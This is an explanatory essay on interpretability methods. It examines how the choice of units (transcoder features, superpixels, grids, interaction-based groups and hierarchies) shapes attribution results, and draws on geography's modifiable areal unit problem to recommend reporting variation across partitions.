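*Circuit Tracing*, from Anthropic, introduced attribution graphs to show how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of active features does not show. To build a graph, researchers replace parts of a language model with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a component's output from its input. The graph shows which features are active on a prompt and how much each contributes to later features and to the word the model outputs.

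These graphs usually contain too many features to read, so researchers combine features that seem to play the same role into "supernodes". For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", they might put several features that respond to Texas into one supernode. According to *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, researchers usually look at many examples of what activates each feature, group the features by intuition and refine the groups by trial and error. This takes an experienced analyst about two hours per prompt.

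The analyst is therefore drawing boundaries again, this time between groups of features. *ADAG* (2026) automates this step with a clustering algorithm that partitions the features in the strict sense, so each belongs to exactly one group. It aims to separate features with opposite effects on the output, because their contributions could cancel out within a group, as could happen with whole organs in the CT scans.

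*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) instead has a language model group the features based on their descriptions. On 100 questions about state capitals, it grouped about 27 of the 45 transcoder features in an average graph and left the rest out. When the graphs used the model's original neurons, it grouped only 32 of 148.

The units also affected which steps appeared in the explanation. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Burlington is", whose answer is Montpelier, the graph built from transcoder features had a supernode for Vermont, which suggests that the model first identifies the state. The graph built from neurons lacked that supernode, so an analyst might conclude that the model goes straight from the city to the capital. This is a single example, and the neurons' descriptions may have been too vague to group. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* reports that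 the method recovered the intermediate step in 97 of the 100 prompts.

Researchers can test a grouping by intervening on it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) suppresses the features grouped under one entity, amplifies those grouped under another, and checks the effect on the answer. For comparison, it also intervenes on features that have the same total influence but are chosen without regard to the groups. If intervening on the groups works better, the groups capture something about how the model computes its answer. But a different grouping of the same features might also pass the test.

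Transcoders also depend on the random seed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trained pairs of transcoders for Gemma 3 4B. In most configurations, more than half of the features that recurred were "neuron features", which closely match one of the model's own neurons. Making the transcoders larger added few new stable features.

### Do conclusions survive a change of dictionary?

Most of these studies compare features, but an analyst cares more about whether the conclusion holds. Li and Subramani (2026) come closest to testing this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, and measured two properties. A circuit is consistent if the same units recur across examples of a task. It is specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing other tasks' circuits does. The table shows their results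 for Gemma-2-2B with three kinds of unit, where "large components" are attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks.

| Units | Share of an example's circuit that recurs in at least half of the examples | Extra loss of accuracy on the circuit's own task |
|---|---|---|
| Large components | 91% to 100% | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| Autoencoder features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

An analyst who studies large components would conclude that the model uses the same machinery for every task, while one who studies neurons or learned features would conclude that tasks have their own machinery, most of which varies between examples.

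Dictionary size mattered much less. Li and Subramani repeated part of the experiment, but not the test of specificity, on three tasks with dictionaries of about 65,000 features per layer instead of 16,000. Consistency stayed the same for two tasks and fell slightly for addition. Both sets of dictionaries came from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. Paulo and Belrose learned from its developers that every autoencoder in it started from the same random seed, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of changing the seed.

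*PhysSAE* (2026) studied neural networks that solve equations from physics, and measured how localised the effects of their features were. The features matched poorly between autoencoder seeds, with an average similarity of about 0.35. Yet the measure of localisation was stable even across separately trained networks, each of which needed its own dictionaries. This measure summarises many features at once, so its stability is less surprising. Hamburg's segregation index was likewise steadier than the scores of individual households.

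Delisle and Tan chose five of the 50 most important features and tried to use them to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". With the original ranking, they never succeeded on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B, which could suggest that these dictionaries had no features controlling grammatical agreement. After they excluded features aligned with the dominant direction, the success rates were 9%, 32% and 4%. Matched features from other seeds gave almost identical rates. In this case, the conclusion depended on how the analyst ranked the features, and hardly at all on the seed.

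### Useful without being unique

A common reply is that a dictionary can be useful without being the only correct one. Paulo and Belrose describe a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Similarly, geographers learn a lot from census tracts, even though a region could be divided in other ways.

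This is a good reply when researchers can check the claim by intervening. If changing a feature's activity reliably changes the model's answer, that direction affects the answer whether or not another dictionary contains it. The reply is weaker for claims that need a complete list of features. The smallest GPT-2 dictionary had no feature for "make sure", but that did not mean GPT-2 failed to represent the phrase. The reply is also weaker for claims about relative importance, since "east" and "north-east" can swap ranks without any change in the model.

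An analyst can make a dictionary more reproducible by keeping it small. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used only 15 features to classify the sentences in a model's reasoning. Across five runs with different seeds, 93.3% of the features matched. However, every kind of reasoning step then has to fit into one of 15 categories, and the analyst chose that number.

Researchers also have to show that a dictionary is useful for their task. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) summarises several disappointing results. In one study, random features did as well as trained ones on three standard tests, including one of how well a feature's description predicts when it is active. In another, simple logistic regression on a model's activations detected concepts better than classifiers built on autoencoder features. But logistic regression needs labelled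 examples, so an analyst who switches to it has to choose the concepts by hand again, as with TCAV.

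## Can one partition be shown to be better than another?

Analysts still have to make choices when they use learned dictionaries, so any partition needs some justification. Researchers usually argue that the units mean something to people, match how the model combines its inputs, or score well on tests. Each argument can justify a partition for a particular question, but none shows that one partition is best for every question.

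### Regions that people recognise

*LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lets the user outline an object, such as a mole in a photograph of skin, or upload an outline an expert has already drawn. A clustering algorithm then divides the areas inside and outside the outline into as many superpixels as the user wants, and LIME scores them as usual. LIME's default segmentation sometimes put parts of the mole and the surrounding skin in the same superpixel, which the outline prevents.

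Twenty people tried both tools and rated LIMEcraft above LIME on every question. One of the largest gaps was in their ratings of how well the superpixel boundaries were chosen, which is unsurprising because LIMEcraft let users draw the boundaries themselves.

Hryniewska and colleagues also added noise to ten images of handwritten digits. When the noise was strong, LIMEcraft's attributions changed less than LIME's. But LIMEcraft kept the outline of the digit fixed, while LIME redrew all its superpixels on every noisy image. The result suggests that some of LIME's sensitivity to noise comes from its superpixel boundaries moving, but it doesn't show that the hand-drawn boundaries are in the right place.

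A bigger problem, which Hryniewska and colleagues acknowledge, is that users won't outline anything they don't expect to matter. Their skin classifier may be an example. When they edited the hairs out of a photograph of a mole, the probability of the original diagnosis, a common mole, fell from 54.79% to 33.54%, and melanoma became the most likely class, though the editing may also have altered the skin under the hairs. A dermatologist would probably outline the mole and ignore the hairs, so the hairs' effect could be divided among several superpixels and be too small in each to notice.

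*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) replaces the expert with Segment Anything (SAM), a large pretrained model that finds objects in photographs. SAM's regions can overlap, for example when it marks both an airliner and its wings. The paper's method, DSEG-LIME, discards regions smaller than 500 pixels, arranges the rest in a tree with parts below wholes, and keeps only the top level. It then assigns each uncovered area to the nearest region to complete the input partition. After LIME scores these regions, the analyst can split the highest-scoring ones into their parts and run LIME again.

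They compared SAM with four conventional algorithms on 100 images, using the classifier EfficientNetB4. They tuned the conventional algorithms to produce about as many segments as SAM, and the average was about 21 per image. The comparison is therefore closer to a pure zoning effect than most. The table shows their results for standard LIME, with the middle columns counting images out of 100:

| Segmentation | Removing the highlighted area changed the prediction | The highlighted area alone preserved the prediction | Average rating by people (1 to 5) |
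|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 72 | 77 | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 3.01 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 3.25 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 2.59 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 1.99 |

The ratings came from 87 people, who each saw 20 images with the classifier's prediction and the five explanations. SAM's explanation got the top rating in 60% of cases. But the participants could not know which parts of the image the classifier had used. Someone who sees the prediction "acoustic guitar" will naturally prefer an explanation that highlights a whole guitar.

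The removal results are better evidence because they involve the classifier. SAM was far ahead when the highlighted area was removed, but not when everything else was removed. Part of its lead probably comes from its somewhat larger highlighted areas, which meant that more of the image was removed. Removing whole objects also helps. When Knab and colleagues split the top regions into parts, removal changed the prediction in only 45 images, not far above SLIC's 39, perhaps because the rest of the object was still visible.

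A model can also rely on something that is not an object. One of their images shows a cross between a horse and a zebra, which the classifier labelled a zebra. With SAM's top-level regions, the explanation highlighted the whole animal. It singled out the zebra-like markings only after they split the animal into parts. SAM can also fail to find any useful regions. In a photograph of a hermit crab on sand, it treated the whole image as one segment, while SLIC at least gave LIME several regions to compare.

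Recognisable regions are a good choice when the question is already about them, for example whether a classifier relies on the mole or the skin around it. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces a dataset for questions of this kind. It contains artificial birds whose body parts researchers can remove one at a time to check directly whether a part affects a classifier's output. Recognisable regions are less suitable for discovering an unexpected cue, because the cue may not follow their boundaries.

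### Units that follow the model's interactions

Only interactions that cross a boundary can make a unit's Shapley value differ from the sum of its members' values. An analyst could therefore let the model decide, by drawing boundaries that no interaction crosses. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, propose an algorithm that does this. It treats two sets of features, *A* and *B*, as interacting if

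$$\bigl|v(A\cup B)-v(A)-v(B)\bigr|>\varepsilon$$

where *v* is now the change in output from the baseline and *ε* is a small threshold.

The algorithm starts with one feature and tests it against all the others together. If it finds no interaction, the feature becomes a group by itself. Otherwise, it splits the other features in half, tests each half, and keeps splitting until it finds the individual features that interact with the first. It groups these with the first feature, tests the group against the remaining features, and continues until no more features join. It then starts again with a feature that has no group yet.

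Their example is a model with the output *x*₁ + 2*x*₂*x*₃, where every input is 1 and every baseline is 0. Adding *x*₁ raises the output by 1 whether or not *x*₂ and *x*₃ are present, so *x*₁ is a separate unit. Adding *x*₂ or *x*₃ alone has no effect, but adding both raises the output by 2, so they form one unit. The scores are 1 for *x*₁ and 2 for the pair. Ordinary Shapley values would give each feature 1, although removing *x*₂ or *x*₃ lowers the output by twice as much as removing *x*₁.

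Once the units are known, their scores are easy to calculate. The units don't interact with each other, so adding one changes the output by the same amount no matter which others are already present, and that amount is its Shapley value. Merging two units gives a unit whose score is the sum of theirs.

This gives a reason to choose between the two partitions of the four-feature model, which outputs 1 if *a* and *b* are both present. The algorithm would produce the units {*a*, *b*}, {*c*} and {*d*}, with scores of 1, 0 and 0. The partition {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*} merges two of these units without changing any total, while the partition {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *d*} separates *a* from *b*, the only features that interact.

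For *n* features, the number of tests grows roughly as *n* log *n*. For 1,000 features, that is on the order of 10,000 tests, while calculating exact Shapley values directly would require 2^1000 outputs.

When all the features interact, as in the output *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, the method puts them in a single unit, which receives all the attribution. Sivill and Flach acknowledge that such an explanation is not useful, though it does show that the model can't be divided.

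The algorithm can also group features that don't interact directly. In the earlier example, *b* interacts separately with *a* and *c*, so the algorithm puts all three in one unit even though *a* and *c* never interact. In an image classifier, a chain of weak interactions between neighbouring pixels could put the whole image in one unit.

A higher threshold prevents this by ignoring weak interactions, but the analyst has to choose it. Suppose the interaction between *a* and *b* is 0.5 and the one between *b* and *c* is 0.05. A threshold of 0.1 gives the units {*a*, *b*} and {*c*}, while a threshold of 0.01 puts all three in one unit. When Sivill and Flach filled in absent features using their correlations with the present ones, the groups varied widely. They say it is hard to know how much correlation to allow before treating two features as linked.

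The algorithm can also miss interactions that cancel each other out. If the output is *x*₁*x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₃ and every input equals 1, testing *x*₁ against the other two together finds nothing, even though *x*₁ interacts with both. The algorithm draws its test inputs at random, which makes exact cancellation unlikely for continuous features but not for binary ones.

In experiments on three artificial functions with seven features each, the algorithm identified every group correctly. Sivill and Flach also report an average error of zero for their scores, compared with 0.34 to 1.14 for ordinary Shapley values. This comparison is weaker evidence, because they counted a group's joint value as the right answer for each of its members. Shapley values divide that joint value between the members, so they were bound to have errors under this measure.

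In Sivill and Flach's test on a dataset of Boston house prices, removing the top-scoring unit left the prediction an average of 0.020 from the baseline, compared with 0.046 for KernelSHAP. However, the top unit can contain several features, while KernelSHAP's always contains one, and they concede that this may make the test less reliable.

*Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI* (Moradi, 2025) groups features by their attribution scores. The method calculates attributions for many cases, links features whose scores tend to be high in the same cases, and looks for clusters in the resulting network. The analyst has to choose how to measure similarity between scores and how many links to keep. Moradi recommends settings that produce similar clusters when the data are resampled.

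But stable clusters may not reflect interactions. If a model adds income and savings, and richer applicants tend to have more of both, their attribution scores will rise and fall together. The method might then group two features that the model treats separately. It also starts from attributions for individual features, so it depends on an earlier partition.

Units without interactions across their boundaries are therefore a good choice for an analyst who wants totals that do not change when units are merged. They can still be hard to understand, since one unit might combine a patch of sky with part of a dog.

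### Scores on insertion and deletion tests

Many researchers compare partitions by their insertion and deletion scores. The four-feature model shows why this can be misleading. Suppose each feature makes up a quarter of the input, and a tester removes or restores one unit at a time, starting with the highest-scored. If we join the outputs with straight lines, the areas under the curves are:

| Units | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
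|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* separately | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*} | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *d*} | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The first two partitions both rank the important features first. Single features get a better deletion score because removing *a* alone eliminates the output, and *a* is only a quarter of the input. The pairs in the second row get a better insertion score because one step restores both *a* and *b*. The two tests therefore rank them differently only because the partitions' steps differ in size. The deletion score is also the same for the partition that keeps *a* and *b* together and the one that separates them.

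Subtracting one score from the other solves both problems in this example. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) recommends a score of this kind. "Pixel flipping" is an older name for removing parts of an image in order of their attribution scores. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) treats insertion and deletion as variants of it.

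Blücher and colleagues ranked several attribution methods, including integrated gradients, on 100 photographs using 40 versions of the test. The versions combined four numbers of superpixels (25, 100, 500 and 5,000), five ways of filling in the removed areas and two networks. They produced 17 different rankings of the same methods when the most important superpixels were removed first, and 23 when the least important were removed first. Blücher and colleagues point out that someone promoting a method could pick a version of the test in which it did best. Of the three choices, the number of superpixels best predicted how far a ranking would differ from the most common one.

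Blücher and colleagues then took the difference between the two scores, as Pihlgren and Främling did when they compared squares with SLIC superpixels. This reduced the number of rankings to seven, which disagreed only about the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The result shows that the combined score ranks attribution methods consistently, but Blücher and colleagues did not test whether it compares partitions fairly.

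A fair comparison would require removal to do similar damage under each partition, which depends on how the tester fills the gaps. Blücher and colleagues removed superpixels at random and measured how well the networks still recognised the image. With simple fills, such as the average colour of the dataset, removing the same share of the image hurt recognition more when the superpixels were small. With such fills, the output therefore drops quickly for small superpixels, however they are ranked. When software instead painted over each gap to match its surroundings, removal hurt recognition more when the superpixels were large.

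LIME's default fill replaces each superpixel with its average colour. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that this fill also hides less information from the model as the number of segments grows, because smaller segments are more uniform in colour. A deletion test can therefore be easy for a fine partition with one fill and hard with another.

The fill affected recognition most, followed by the number of superpixels and then their shape. A comparison between squares and superpixels is therefore more trustworthy than one between coarse and fine units, if the number of units and the fill are the same. It is still not neutral, because with the simple fills, networks recognised images better when the missing areas were SAM segments. Perhaps a grey area with the outline of a dog can still be recognised as a dog.

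Attributions also score better when the test resembles the way they were calculated. Shapley values generally did best when they used the same fill as the test. Using a different fill lowered the score by up to 0.07, compared with a highest score of 0.47 in the main comparison. A test that removes squares may similarly favour attributions calculated for squares, although Blücher and colleagues did not examine this.

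Consistency between repeated runs has a different bias. It favours coarse partitions, because they have fewer units to score and rank. Knab and colleagues found that an average of 2.6 segments switched between positive and negative scores across runs with SAM, compared with 31.3 with Quickshift. They attribute the difference to Quickshift's larger number of segments, and say that the rankings were about equally consistent. In the document study by Telnoff and colleagues, the most consistent partition was also coarse, a grid of 16 cells.

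Good insertion and deletion scores therefore support the fairly narrow claim that, with these units, this fill and these steps, an attribution finds areas whose removal changes the output. That may be enough for an analyst who wants to know which areas to remove.

### Planting a known cue

A stronger test is to give the model a known cue, then check which partitions reveal it. The test requires the model to use the cue, which is hard to ensure. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects in the centre and near the edge. The network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects near the edge, so an attribution that ignored the centre would have been correct.

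Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by setting a network's weights by hand. The network counts the pixels of certain colours and reports which colour is most common. Its input images contain coloured patches on a plain background, so every pixel in the patches matters equally and the background doesn't matter. They then ran LIME with three segmentation algorithms and compared the attributions with the known answer. Their measure, the F1 score, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when most of the attribution falls on the patches and covers them well.

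LIME scored below 0.5 with Felzenszwalb's method, between 0.5 and 0.6 with Quickshift, and above 0.6 with SAM. The network, images and attribution method were the same, so this is good evidence that one segmentation can be more accurate than another. But a uniform patch on a plain background is an easy object for SAM to find. The result might differ for a cue without clear edges, such as a faint texture across the whole image. The three algorithms may also have produced different numbers of segments.

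Zhang and colleagues also used the hand-built network to check the insertion and deletion tests. They ranked attribution methods by each test and by how well they matched the known answer. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion. They then changed the network so that it responded unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might respond to a partly blanked-out photograph. The correlations fell to 0.02 and 0.47, so the insertion test was almost useless for telling which methods were accurate. This experiment compared methods, but unfamiliar images could distort a comparison between partitions in the same way.

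Researchers can also plant cues in trained networks. *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) tested seven attribution methods on 36 classifiers with hidden triggers, which are patterns that make the classifier give a wrong answer. The triggers varied in colour, shape, texture, position and size. Six of the methods failed to highlight the whole trigger. Some of these failures may not be errors, since a classifier might respond to only part of a trigger. Repeating the experiment with one attribution method and several partitions would show which units reveal which kinds of trigger.

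The choice of partition does not always matter in such tests. In the chest X-ray study by Achara and colleagues, grids and superpixels revealed the planted shortcut about equally well, but that shortcut was very strong. An analyst choosing a partition this way should therefore plant a cue similar in size, shape and strength to the one they are worried about. A partition that reveals a bright corner patch may still miss a faint watermark that crosses several objects.

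## What can be done when several partitions are defensible?

Planting a cue can rule out some partitions, but several may pass the test, as grids and superpixels both did in the chest X-ray study. The analyst doesn't have to choose just one. Some methods score a whole hierarchy of units or average over many partitions. The analyst can also report how much the results vary across partitions, or test a single region directly. Each of these approaches still requires the analyst to make some choices.

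### Hierarchies

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, scores single features but takes their groups into account. Unlike the Shapley value, it averages a feature's contribution only over orders that add the members of each group consecutively.

Take the model that outputs 1 if *a*, *b* and *c* are all present, and group *a* with *b*. This excludes two of the six orders, those in which *c* arrives between *a* and *b*. In the remaining four, the last feature to arrive, which gets all the credit, is *c* twice and *a* and *b* once each. Other groupings work the same way:

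| Groups | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| {*a*, *b*} and {*c*} | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| {*a*, *c*} and {*b*} | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| {*b*, *c*} and {*a*} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The model treats the three features alike, but the one left out of the pair always ranks first.

SHAP's partition explainer extends the idea to a tree, in which large groups contain smaller ones. The scores inside any group add up to the score the group would get as a single unit, so an analyst can read the same explanation at several scales without contradiction. But the analyst has to supply the tree or accept the software's default.

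In a binary partition tree, each split that separates the features of an interaction divides the credit equally between the two sides. Every such tree therefore gives each feature in a two-feature interaction half the credit. The choice of tree can change how credit is divided only for interactions among three or more features.

A tree also requires fewer queries than exact Shapley values. A region *d* levels down has *d* neighbouring branches above it, each of which can be present or absent, so the method considers 2^*d* combinations for each of the 2^*d* regions at that level. The number of queries therefore grows as 4^*d*, the square of the number of regions. For 64 regions, the tree needs about 4,000 queries, while exact Shapley values need 18 quintillion.

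Software for images usually stops splitting regions long before it reaches single pixels. It repeatedly splits the region with the highest total score, using two queries per split, until it reaches its query limit. It then divides each remaining region's score evenly among its pixels.

The default tree for images cuts rectangles in half along their longer side. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, in *ShapBPT*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, build the tree from the picture instead. They start with single pixels and repeatedly merge the two neighbouring regions for which

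$$(\text{colour range})^2\times\text{area}\times\sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

is smallest, where all three quantities describe the merged region. They then score both trees with the same formula, so the comparison shows how much the tree matters.

The picture-based tree did better across seven experiments with budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 queries. These included image classifiers, an object detector and a system that looks for defects in hazelnuts. Twenty people also ranked four explanations for each of four photographs, putting the picture-based tree first in 51% of the rankings and the rectangles first in 6%. Like the ratings of SAM's explanations, these rankings measure preference rather than accuracy.

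One of the seven experiments helps explain the advantage. It used an artificial model whose output is the share of an object's pixels that are visible. Pixels don't interact in this model, so every tree would give the same scores if the software followed it down to single pixels. With a limited budget, the software stops sooner, and a rectangle that covers part of the object and part of the background spreads its score over both. A picture-based tree therefore does better partly because it reaches the object's edge in fewer splits. This helps less when the cue has no clear edge, because the tree merges the cue with its surroundings early on.

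Analysts who work with tabular data can choose between feature hierarchies that look equally sensible. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* explains a model of house prices with two hand-made hierarchies. One groups an area's median income with its population, and puts latitude and longitude in another group. The other groups income with population and the average number of occupants. The notebook calls tree-based scores "nice estimation of SHAP values", but the supporting chart includes only automatically built binary trees, so it does not show how far the scores from the two hand-made hierarchies disagree.

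*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) keeps several scales at once without a tree-based formula. It extracts light and dark shapes, which can be nested, from an image and calculates their Shapley values together. Because the shapes overlap, they do not partition the input, and nested shapes split the credit. Suppose a model's output depends only on a small circle inside a rectangle. Whichever shape is added first reveals the circle, so each scores 1/2. The heatmap sums the scores of all the shapes that cover a pixel, so the circle gets 1 and the rest of the rectangle gets 1/2, even though only the circle affects the output.

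### Averaging over partitions

RISE, the method that did well with few masks in Pihlgren and Främling's comparison, never settles on one set of boundaries. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, start each mask as a small grid and make each cell visible with a fixed probability. They enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, which softens the edges between cells, and crop it at a random position. The boundaries therefore fall in a different place in every mask. The score of pixel *λ* is

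$$S(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(I\odot M)\;\big|\;M(\lambda)=1\bigr]$$

where *I* is the image, *M* is a random mask and *f* is the model's output. In words, it is the average output over the masks that leave the pixel visible.

The four-feature model, which outputs 1 if *a* and *b* are both present, shows what averaging can achieve. Suppose each query divides the features into two pairs and makes each pair visible half of the time:

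| Pairs | Score of *a* and *b* | Score of *c* and *d* |
|---|---|---|
| {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*} | 1 | 1/2 |
| {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *d*} | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {*a*, *d*} and {*b*, *c*} | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average of all three | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The average ranks the right features first, even though two of the three pairings give all four features the same score. But the result depends on how often each pairing is drawn. If the analyst's software never drew the first pairing, all four features would tie.

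*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes RISE's score as an average under whatever distribution of masks the analyst uses, so the score depends on that choice. RISE shifts its grid at random, which averages over the grid's position but not its cell size. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses 4,000 masks of 8 by 8 cells. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell would be 28 pixels across, so RISE would spread the credit for a smaller cue over its surroundings. A variant called MFPP can show finer detail because it draws its masks from segmentations at several scales, but *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) notes that finer fragments take more time.

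In *XRAI*, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) combine several segmentations to avoid relying on one set of segmentation settings. They calculate integrated gradients once with a black baseline and once with a white one. They also segment the image six times with Felzenszwalb's method, from fine to coarse, and pool all the segments. XRAI then repeatedly picks the segment with the highest attribution per pixel, counting only pixels it has not already covered, and ranks the segments in the order it picks them.

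This can settle the earlier conflict between rows and columns, where the quarters of an image scored 5 and 0 in the top row and 3 and 3 in the bottom row. If the pool contains both rows and both columns, XRAI picks the left column first because it has the highest average, 4 per quarter. It picks the bottom row next, which adds a quarter that scored 3, and the quarter that scored 0 comes last. This order is sensible, and the extra segmentations need no more queries. But all six segmentations come from one algorithm that follows colour edges, so a cue without such edges may not match any segment in the pool.

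A combined result can also hide disagreement between partitions. A region that scores 0.9 under half of the partitions and 0.1 under the others has the same average as one that always scores 0.5. In the table of pairs, a reader who saw only the average would not know that it came from a single pairing. Tuson, Yap and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating geography into a new generalized theoretical and statistical framework*, raise the same concern about maps. When even the smallest zones could be drawn differently, they see no justification for relying on one result or a summary of all of them, and they recommend reporting how much the results vary.

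### Reporting how much the result varies

Tuson and colleagues give a good example of such a report. They merged small census areas in Perth, Australia, with about 430 residents each, into zones of about 10,000 people in 100 different ways. Each time, they marked the zones where residents went to emergency departments for mental health problems unusually often. They coloured each small area by how many of the 100 maps had marked it. An area marked on one map had a 65% chance of being marked on another. The chance was also 65% for crime in London, and 74% for low incomes in the US state of Georgia.

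An analyst can partition a photograph in several ways and count how often each pixel belongs to a top-ranked unit. Geographers have simple ways to produce such partitions. *Geographic distribution of vestibular schwannomas in West Scotland between 2000-2015*, a study of a tumour of the ear nerve, picked ten postal districts at random, assigned each of the 312 districts to the nearest one, and repeated this 200 times. Picking 49 random pixels as centres would divide a photograph in the same way. To cover the scale effect too, an analyst can repeat this with different numbers of units, as *The effect of the modifiable areal unit problem on ecological model inference* does for Australia with 100 sets of zones at each of seven sizes.

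A useful report would give three results for each region: the range of its scores, how often it ranks near the top, and whether its score ever changes sign. The four-feature model is small enough to calculate the first two exactly, using Shapley values for all 15 possible partitions:

| Feature | Lowest and highest score of its unit | Partitions in which its unit ranks first or ties |
|---|---|---|
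| *a* | 1/2 and 1 | 15 of 15 |
| *b* | 1/2 and 1 | 15 of 15 |
| *c* | 0 and 1 | 8 of 15 |
| *d* | 0 and 1 | 8 of 15 |

The features the model uses are always in a top unit, while the other two appear in one only when they share a unit with *a* or *b*. No score changes sign in this model, but in the sentiment example the sign flips, from +0.1 for "good" to −1 for "not good".

These counts depend on which grids the analyst includes, so they are not probabilities. Adding ten nearly identical grids adds ten to the count for whatever result they share. Statisticians have a similar debate about multiverse analysis, which repeats a study under every reasonable set of choices about the data. *IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes interpretations that focus on the estimates from those that focus on the choices behind them, and argues that the usual charts serve the second kind badly. According to *Towards a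 Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026), a specification curve plots the estimates in order and displays the choices that led to each one. For attributions, such a chart could show that a patch of lawn ranks first only when the grid squares are large, which a count would not show.

Researchers have started to do this for explanations, but mostly by varying choices other than the partition. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) retrains a model under many equally acceptable settings and tests whether the attributions amount to one explanation or several. It reports how much support each explanation has and which settings lead to it.

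Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, compared several partitions on a network that marks flooded areas in radar images. They masked squares 8, 32 and 128 pixels wide, with and without overlap, and superpixels of matching sizes. A narrow river could score differently as part of a large square than as a superpixel that followed its course. The value used to fill the masked regions mattered at least as much. In images that were mostly water, the water counted against the network's prediction of water when they replaced it with the average background value, but mostly in favour when they used the lowest value in the image. They judged the effect of the squares and superpixels by eye, so they don't report how often the highest-scoring region changed.

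Geographers have also tried to predict sensitivity without redrawing any zones. Duque, Laniado and Polo (2018), in *S-maup*, propose a test for whether merging areas will noticeably change how a variable is distributed. Its statistic is

$$M=\frac{1/\bigl(1+e^{-2.188+7.031\theta}\bigr)}{1+0.516\,\theta^{1.287}\,e^{(5.319-5.532\theta)\rho}}$$

where *θ* is the number of merged regions divided by the number of original areas, and *ρ* measures how similar neighbouring areas are. A value above a critical level signals sensitivity. In an example about wages in South Africa, the test suggested that 206 municipalities could be merged into 136 regions but no fewer. Duque and colleagues checked this with 1,000 random mergers into 136 regions, and at least 98.7% of the estimates for each variable stayed within the original margin of error.

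The test's assumptions do not fit heatmaps well, although applying it would require no extra queries. Duque and colleagues fitted the formula to simulated data in which each area's value depends on its neighbours, and they merged areas by averaging. A group Shapley value is not an average of pixel scores, so the test suits, at most, methods such as integrated gradients. It also defines sensitivity as a change in variance, which is a poor guide to which region ranks first. When neighbouring values were very similar, as they often are in heatmaps, the test detected only 49% of the sensitive cases with 900 areas.

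Sensitivity analysis is therefore the remedy from geography that transfers best to attribution, though geographers often skip it. Cai and Hao (2025), in *Guiding Geospatial Analysis Processes in Dealing with Modifiable Areal Unit Problems*, blame a lack of expertise, the mental effort and limited resources. They propose software that warns analysts when their choice of zones could affect a result and helps them try others. Attribution software could do the same more easily, since it already has access to the model.

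### Removing a region, or keeping only that region

When an analyst already suspects a particular region, such as the identification code on a scanned invoice, there is no need to divide the rest of the input. The analyst can remove the region and measure the change in the output, or keep only that region and see how much of the output remains. In the earlier notation, the two results for a region *R* are

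$$\text{removal}=v(N)-v(N\setminus R),\qquad \text{keep-only}=v(R)-v(\varnothing)$$

The effect of removing a region *R* and the effect of keeping only *R* don't depend on how the rest of the input is partitioned. The removal effect includes every interaction that involves *R*, while the keep-only effect includes only those entirely inside it. Their average is the Shapley value of *R* when everything else is treated as a single unit.

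Removal alone can miss a cue that appears twice, like the two signs of an emergency in the hospital note. Suppose a photograph has two watermarks, A and B, and a classifier outputs 1 when it sees the marks it needs and 0 otherwise:

| What the classifier needs | Effect of removing A | Output with only A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A or B | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
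| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If either watermark is enough, an analyst who only removed A would wrongly conclude that the classifier does not use it. Keeping only A shows that it is sufficient. If the classifier needs both watermarks, keeping only A shows no effect, but removing A does. The two tests together distinguish all four cases, whereas their average is the same for these two.

*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) uses keep-only tests to find a set of superpixels that reproduces the original prediction by itself. Other sets may also be sufficient. For example, if either of two watermarks is enough to produce the prediction, a set containing only one of them would pass.

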